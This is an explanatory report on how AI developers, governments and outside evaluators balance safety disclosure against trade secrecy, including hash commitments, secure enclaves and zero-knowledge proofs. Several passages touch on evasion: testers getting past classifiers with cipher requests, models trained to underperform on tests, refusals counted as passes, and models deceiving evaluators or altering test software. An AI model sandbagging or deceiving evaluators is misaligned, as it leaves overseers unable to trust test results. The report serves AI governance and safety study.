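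But a rival can do the same calculation. If it reads that a model could complete ten-hour tasks six months ago, it can multiply by 2.8 and guess 28 hours. Even if it thinks only that the doubling time is between three and five months, its estimate will fall between 23 and 40 hours.

Delaying publication conceals more when a model departs from the trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, so a rival relying on the trend would have underestimated Anthropic until the results came out. But overseers most need early notice of such jumps. A developer can get around this by giving officials the result immediately and publishing it when the model goes on sale, since rivals can then test the model themselves.

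### Confidential reports to governments

Governments already receive information that the public doesn't. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send quarterly summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The reports must describe how a model has been used and how the developer expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

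In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues point out that neither set of rules specifies what a developer must disclose about the models it uses internally. A quarterly summary could therefore be thorough or nearly empty, and the Office of Emergency Services would need staff who can tell the difference.

The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, get access to models before release and have also tested safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and responses. Government testers found several ways past them, including requests written in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Restricted disclosure worked well here because it fixed a safety problem and nobody had to publish anything a rival could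 use. Testers often have little time, however. In their paper on access for evaluators, Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The secret American framework

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to let the government use their strongest models ahead of release, by as much as 30 days. Participation is voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had finalised a testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Outsiders don't know what standards it sets or whether companies are disclosing new breakthroughs. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a company took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed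 that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

A Semafor columnist offered a partial defence. He accepted that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or checks car safety that way. But he thought the government had little to hide, because the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. He saw the framework's main use as giving the government early knowledge of new AI capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

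That is a reasonable argument for keeping results secret, but a weaker one for keeping the standards secret, because a rival that learned how the government judges hacking ability would not learn how well Astra had done. Publishing the test tasks would be a mistake, since developers could train on them, but the government could describe what it tests for and what happens when a model does badly. The public could then judge whether the process was serious without seeing any scores.

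### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, then set out evaluators' own terms: full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and openness about the access they receive.

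Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

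Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

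Both replies are consistent with a company having a lot of control over a report, because it can shape the report by deciding what is confidential, even without approving the wording. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but evaluators, unlike most suppliers, are hired to tell the public whether their customer is dangerous.

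Anthropic's final terms were more generous than the early talks suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

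| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
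| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But a term quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lets Apollo report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They barely weaken OpenAI's competitive position, since a rival learns only that Apollo's report has a gap.

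Critics thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this condition appears in Apollo's own announcement.

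### What METR and Redwood left out

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was subject to milder versions of these pressures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

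According to Reuters, METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

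That admission is more worrying than the redactions, because readers can see where a passage was redacted but can't tell where the investigators softened a sentence so that the next company would let them in. It also suggests that a company can influence a report without using any contractual right, as long as it controls future access.

### Why risk information and trade secrets overlap

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons both for redacting the company's public reports and for showing some safety information only to evaluators. Its examples of commercially sensitive information are compute and training. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such secrets can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

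Overseers and rivals often want the same information because the facts that make a model risky are often the facts that make it good. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to undermine oversight. Checking this means looking at the training data and how the company rewarded the model, which would also interest a competitor. Records of computing power can expose an undisclosed training run, but they also show how a company divides its resources. Architecture may affect how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify it.

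METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case. The evaluators worked with internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could speed up its competitors. Readers need to know what caused the acceleration to judge how dangerous it is, but a rival that knew the cause could try to reproduce it.

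Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions along those lines. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would give others "a roadmap" and so increase the risks METR is worried about. Although this argument is convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, it is probably correct.

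Even with the redactions, rivals were left with plenty of information about Anthropic's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the main findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and most of the acceleration came from AI. The company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Anthropic could have redacted any of these facts that were not already public.

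The confidential arrangement protected Anthropic's methods much better than its competitive position. This was unavoidable in this case because the safety finding was the speed of progress itself. A rival deciding whether to invest in automated research learned that automated research was working for a competitor, although the estimated speedup was uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

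### What confidentiality costs

When few people read the evidence, everyone else has to trust them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's view that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Ambiguous evidence makes this worse, and METR acknowledged that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where they are relying on trust. It would help more to let a second organisation read the same evidence and report any disagreement, as the evaluators ask companies to do in their open letter.

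Confidential access also exposes evaluators to capture, because developers choose them and decide how much they see. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than an overseer.

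Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten readers and about 63% with 100. This favours small teams, but a small team is easier to influence and will miss more.

Evaluators that hold the secrets of several developers are attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers are vulnerable too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

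Evaluators can also unintentionally carry knowledge between companies. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company depends on METR to keep its secrets from the other. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, during which people can't take certain jobs. Long cooling-off periods may be hard to sustain because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to.

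Other industries have faced similar problems. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, and banks don't choose them.

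### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates in the last column are forecasts from January 2026, when their paper appeared. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying several versions of a model, with some internal information | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
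| AAL-2 | Months, with some view of the models' internals, safety documents, compute records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
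| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic look closest to AAL-2, though they covered only one question. The American government's 30 days and the six weeks in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are closer in length to AAL-1. Anthropic's own three tiers measure how far Anthropic trusts each evaluator with its information and with publishing, whereas a reader needs to know how far to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

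The proposal separates what auditors see from what they publish. Outside readers would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit, and someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. These two requirements would address the capture of auditors by the company and the public's reliance on a single evaluator's word. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system, but the same requirements would also constrain the auditors.

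Developers have the strongest competitive reason to resist the higher levels, because ruling out fraud requires giving outsiders access to everything. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected computing environments whose contents the machine's operator can't read, might eventually allow some checks without that exposure. None of the embedded arrangements announced so far seems to include an independent body that reads the unredacted reports.

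## Can a developer prove a safety result without showing the rest?

Auditors who want to rule out fraud have to read almost everything a developer has. Cryptography can let outsiders check a result without reading the secret material. A hash commitment fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. A secure enclave runs an agreed test on a hidden model and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden model produced a stated output. Anthropic already uses hash commitments on a large scale, but AI evaluators have only run trials of enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

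### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string today and the file next year, and anyone can hash the file to check that it matches.

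A developer can publish hashes of its reports in place of the reports themselves, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Over 99% of the flaws that the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the reports, including those on attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

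A hash doesn't show that the document is any good. Carlini and colleagues admit that, as far as a reader can tell, the files "could be empty." Until Anthropic publishes a document, its hash is only a claim, though the company would be embarrassed to abandon it.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of these commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. An entry starts as a hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainers, the entry also shows the flaw's severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it names the software and the type of flaw. Withdrawn commitments stay in the ledger with a label. Otherwise, a company could commit to many claims and keep only the ones that turned out to be true. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it listed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs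 a saved copy of the page.

A developer could use the same method for test results by publishing a hash of its full report on the day it finished testing. Showing the report to a regulator months later would then prove that it hadn't rewritten the results in between. Hashing the score alone wouldn't keep it secret, because a rival who knew that the file contained only a whole number from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. With 128 random bits, the rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 strings for each score.

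Even if a ledger's commitments hide their contents perfectly, rivals can count the entries and see how quickly the number grows. They can do this with Anthropic's ledger, though they can't learn from it how any unpublished attack works.

### How an enclave vouches for a test

A secure enclave can show that a result came from a particular test of a particular model, which a hash commitment can't. Without an enclave, normally either the developer has to give the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where they might end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave lets the two sides keep the weights and questions secret from each other.

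The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an employee of the cloud company who inspected the memory could not read it.

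As the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. A user compares the hashes with those of software they trust. The comparison is most useful when the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, because the user can then rebuild the software and calculate the hashes independently. The user also sends a random number that must appear in the attestation, so nobody can reuse an old one. The user sends secrets only after these checks.

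Users still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to work together, because together they could defeat the protection. Anyone who obtained the secrets burned into the chips could defeat it too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several known attacks on particular kinds of enclave. It suggests running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. That would make the result harder to fake but the confidential data easier to steal, since breaking one enclave would be enough to leak it.

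### A protocol that releases one bit

Trask and colleagues describe two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can send both balances to an enclave, which announces who has more, deletes the numbers and shuts down. A developer could use the same method to show that a model's score is below a threshold.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that publishes a model's score. A small change would let it publish a yes or no instead. For the earlier example of a hacking test with a threshold of 60 out of 100, the changed protocol would show whether the model's score crossed the threshold without revealing the score.

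1. The developer, the evaluator and the regulator agree on the test program. Its last line compares the score with 60 and outputs either "below 60" or "60 or above".
2. A cloud company starts an enclave that contains the program. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt files for it, and a private key that never leaves it. The chip signs the public key along with the hashes of the software.
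3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and the hashes.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with the questions and the correct answers.
5. The enclave decrypts the files and hashes the weights, the questions and the program. It then runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest.
6. The enclave signs a statement containing the three hashes and the one-bit result, sends it to a public log and shuts down, which destroys the keys.

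| Party | Provides | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Program, hashes, the result | Questions, exact score |
| Evaluator | Questions and correct answers | Program, hashes, the result | Weights, the model's answers, exact score |
| Cloud company | The machine | Encrypted files, their size and the length of the run | The contents of the files |
| Public and rivals | Nothing | Program, hashes, the result | Everything else |

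Some information can still leak. The cloud company can estimate the model's size fairly well from the size of the encrypted weights, unless the developer pads the file. Rivals can also see from the log each time the developer tests a new model, because new weights have a new hash.

The program must also run only as often as the developer has agreed. Each run with a new threshold can halve the range of possible scores, so an evaluator choosing the thresholds would need at most seven runs to find an exact whole-number score between 0 and 100. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it, so the developer could refuse a second run.

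Approval is harder when the code is secret. A developer may not want the evaluator to read the program that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave and are too simple to be trade secrets.

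In the one-bit version, the evaluator never reads the model's answers, so it can't notice if the model refused half the questions or if the marking program marked a correct answer wrong. Tests that need human graders wouldn't work at all.

### Trials of enclaves

In 2024 Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial evaluation in a secure enclave. They tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a five-row sample from a dataset of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in the enclave, and that the enclave certified it had run only code both sides had approved. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code but not its data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves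 for AI Evaluation*, the partners' own account, described the test as small-scale. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure, but neither had a secret at stake because the model and the data were already public.

The 2025 *Attestable Audits* prototype was larger, although it also used a public model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The prototype was slow and expensive because their type of enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models.

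| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| The same number of ordinary processors, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

According to the paper's headline figures, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The prices in the table suggest that the 21.7 figure compares ordinary processors without an enclave to a GPU, and that the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Either way, the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

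On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

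This trial used real secrets, and its enclave included an Nvidia H100 GPU, which removes the main reason the 2025 prototype was slow. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they cite a 2023 Nvidia blog post for that figure and don't report measuring it in the trial. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles now.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary components that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system either, because building it requires private signing keys. An enclave is supposed to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud company, but in this trial Google ran the cloud, owned the model, and used its own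 services to sign and verify the attestation. AVERI's prompts were probably safe, but partly because Google had little reason to cheat so publicly.

Model size is another limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s inside the same protected environment. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as the next step.

All these trials relied on hardware or services from American companies, which a Chinese developer or government might not accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant for that situation. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source processor that checks what the chip does. This processor could certify that a model has not exceeded a certain score, or that its training used less than a certain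 amount of computing power, without revealing the exact figures. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but acknowledge that several technical problems are unsolved and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip manufacturer. To see how one can work, suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know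 which one is red.

A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof published as a short file that anyone can check without further contact with the prover. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to prove test results for models with private weights. The software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct run has to satisfy. This step also produces a large key for making proofs and a tiny one for checking them. The developer then runs the model on the test as usual and, for each output, makes a proof that weights with a particular hash produced that output from that input.

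Publishing all the proofs would reveal the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train a copy. The developer can instead publish only one further proof, which shows that all the others are valid and that they add up to a certain accuracy. If this proof also compared the accuracy with a threshold, it would reveal only whether the accuracy is above that threshold.

Producing these proofs took a great deal of computation in 2024. The largest language model in the experiments, a version of nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters. One proof took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, though checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so proving one-token answers to 500 questions would have taken about 16 days on one machine, though many machines could share the work. GPT-3 has 700,000 times as many parameters. If the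 time grew in proportion, which is only a rough guide, proving one token from GPT-3 would have taken about 60 years. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the method was orders of magnitude slower than the alternatives.

These proofs also leak information that matters to rivals. South and colleagues acknowledge that their system implicitly reveals the model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer. That alone would tell a rival very little, since almost all language models are transformers. But the researchers also say future versions might be able to hide the number of layers, which suggests that the current proofs reveal it. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR.

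These experiments used a public test, which wouldn't be acceptable for questions about making a pathogen. A developer could publish only a hash of the questions, but South and colleagues point out that a score on an unknown test carries no information by itself. A trusted party would have to vouch for the questions.

### What the trials kept secret

Most work on enclaves aims to protect the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular. Google DeepMind presented its trial as a way to stop models from being trained on the test questions. Neither was mainly about hiding a result from rivals.

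| Trial | Weights | Questions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, 2024 | Public | Public, but handled as if secret | Available to the partners |
| zkSNARK experiments, 2024 | Private by design | Public | Accuracy public; individual outputs hidden if the developer chooses |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Public in the prototype, private by design | Public in the prototype, private by design | Scores public |
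| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2026 | Private | Private | Evaluators could read the model's responses |

Trask and colleagues chose not to publish scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. None of the trials released only a yes-or-no result.

Enclaves could still indirectly help a developer keep secrets from rivals, because an evaluator who sees fewer secrets has fewer to leak. But enclaves can't replace embedded evaluators, because a test program can't interview staff, as METR did at Anthropic.

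### What no proof settles

A proof can tie a result to a model and a test, but it can't show that the test drew out the model's full ability. The signed program fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, so a reader can confirm those settings but not whether better prompts or fine-tuning would have raised the score. Astra's test of tacit laboratory knowledge shows the risk, since the model passed OpenAI's threshold of 80% only when refusals counted as successes. If an enclave had counted refusals as failures, it would have correctly signed "below 80%" and misled anyone who relied on that result.

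A developer could also train a model to deliberately do badly on tests. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this "a very difficult open problem". Their chips might be able to verify that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard without exposing private details of the training.

A developer could cheat more easily by choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, and then published the best one. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead, and the proof of that score would still be valid. To catch this, a regulator would need a complete list of the versions tested, which depends on record-keeping and inspection rather than cryptography.

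The model in use may also differ from the one that was tested. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping in an unaudited model as a feature for future set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues designed a partial solution where a user's session runs in an enclave that checks the model's hash against the public log before answering. South and colleagues instead let users challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the audited weights. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. But neither method helps much with internal deployment, where the only users are the developer's own staff.

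Small changes to a model can also affect its test results. The *Attestable Audits* prototype tested a version of Llama compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. A further attestation can show which full model a compressed version came from. On the general-knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although they also ran with different settings. If 55% had been a danger threshold, the signed result would have shown a model below it when the full version was above it. Better software around a model can also raise its abilities without changing the weights or their hash.

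A proof also can't show that the test measures the danger. South and colleagues write that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself." The language-model trials so far used fairly short prompts, which are much easier to run in a sealed environment than the tests from which OpenAI learned most about Astra. For example, Astra had web access when it attacked the browser, and an enclave designed to stop data from leaving can't easily give a model the open internet.

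Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that altered its test software would change the hash and stop the run. That would need continuous checks, since the attestation they describe covers software as it loads. They note that an administrator with access could change the code after the chip had signed the hash.

Even if a developer releases only a yes-or-no result, either answer narrows a rival's estimate of the model's capabilities. Rivals have good reason to discount unverified claims about an internal model, but a signature from a secure enclave removes much of that doubt, so they can plan around the result with more confidence. The same credibility would help a developer that wanted its warning to persuade others to slow down.

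## Should US developers keep publishing when Chinese developers publish little?

A signed result is useful only if a developer wants to publish one, and Chinese developers publish very little about dangerous capabilities. American companies may therefore be giving these rivals valuable information and getting almost none in return.

### How little Chinese developers publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, counted the safety results published by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The count covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and nine of those results were available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813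 models.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes how the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about a named model. They counted results on harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and dangerous capabilities, but not general statements. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a reader can't connect that to any particular model.

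Developers likely published dangerous-capability results for fewer than 31 models, because a toxicity score was enough to qualify. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

The 3.6% figure probably overstates the gap. SemiAnalysis counted every variant separately and did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would score 10%, but it would score 100% if it had released only that size. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies. The count also includes 116 research models, doesn't capture private testing, and has no American figures for comparison. American developers sometimes skip reports too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

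The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem of variants by comparing one flagship model per company, and the Chinese companies still do badly. In its summer 2026 index, the institute gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. It found no mention of biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, and no details of such testing for Zhipu's GLM-5. But the French company Mistral also got an F, and the American company xAI scored lower overall than Zhipu or Alibaba. Four American companies do most of the publishing, so the contrast is as much between them and everyone else as between the two countries.

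### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law regulates AI companies quite strictly, but it focuses on matters other than dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, national rules require companies to register their algorithms, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and record the sources of their training data. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* quotes the previous edition of the institute's study, which concluded that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

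None of these national rules explicitly covers the risks that dangerous-capability evaluations measure. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes regulators as concerned mostly with information security and politically sensitive content, and Chinese laboratories as generally treating safety as compliance. If the law doesn't require testing models for biological-weapons capabilities, a company that sees safety this way has little reason to run such tests, let alone publish the results.

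China's official guidance on AI risks goes further than its law. On 14 September 2026 China published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that models might gain access without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. The framework creates no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do. An October 2025 revision added an article on AI to the national Cybersecurity Law. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the article promises stronger risk monitoring and evaluation by the government. A draft voluntary standard from Shanghai would go further, listing help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the capabilities that evaluators should watch for, though its detailed requirements concentrate on cyberattacks.

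### Who tests Chinese models?

Some of the testing is done inside China by CAICT, a research institute linked to the state, which released results in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But CAICT leaves the models' names out of most of the results it reports. Chinese officials and readers learn that a problem exists without a company being embarrassed, but customers can't tell which model to avoid.

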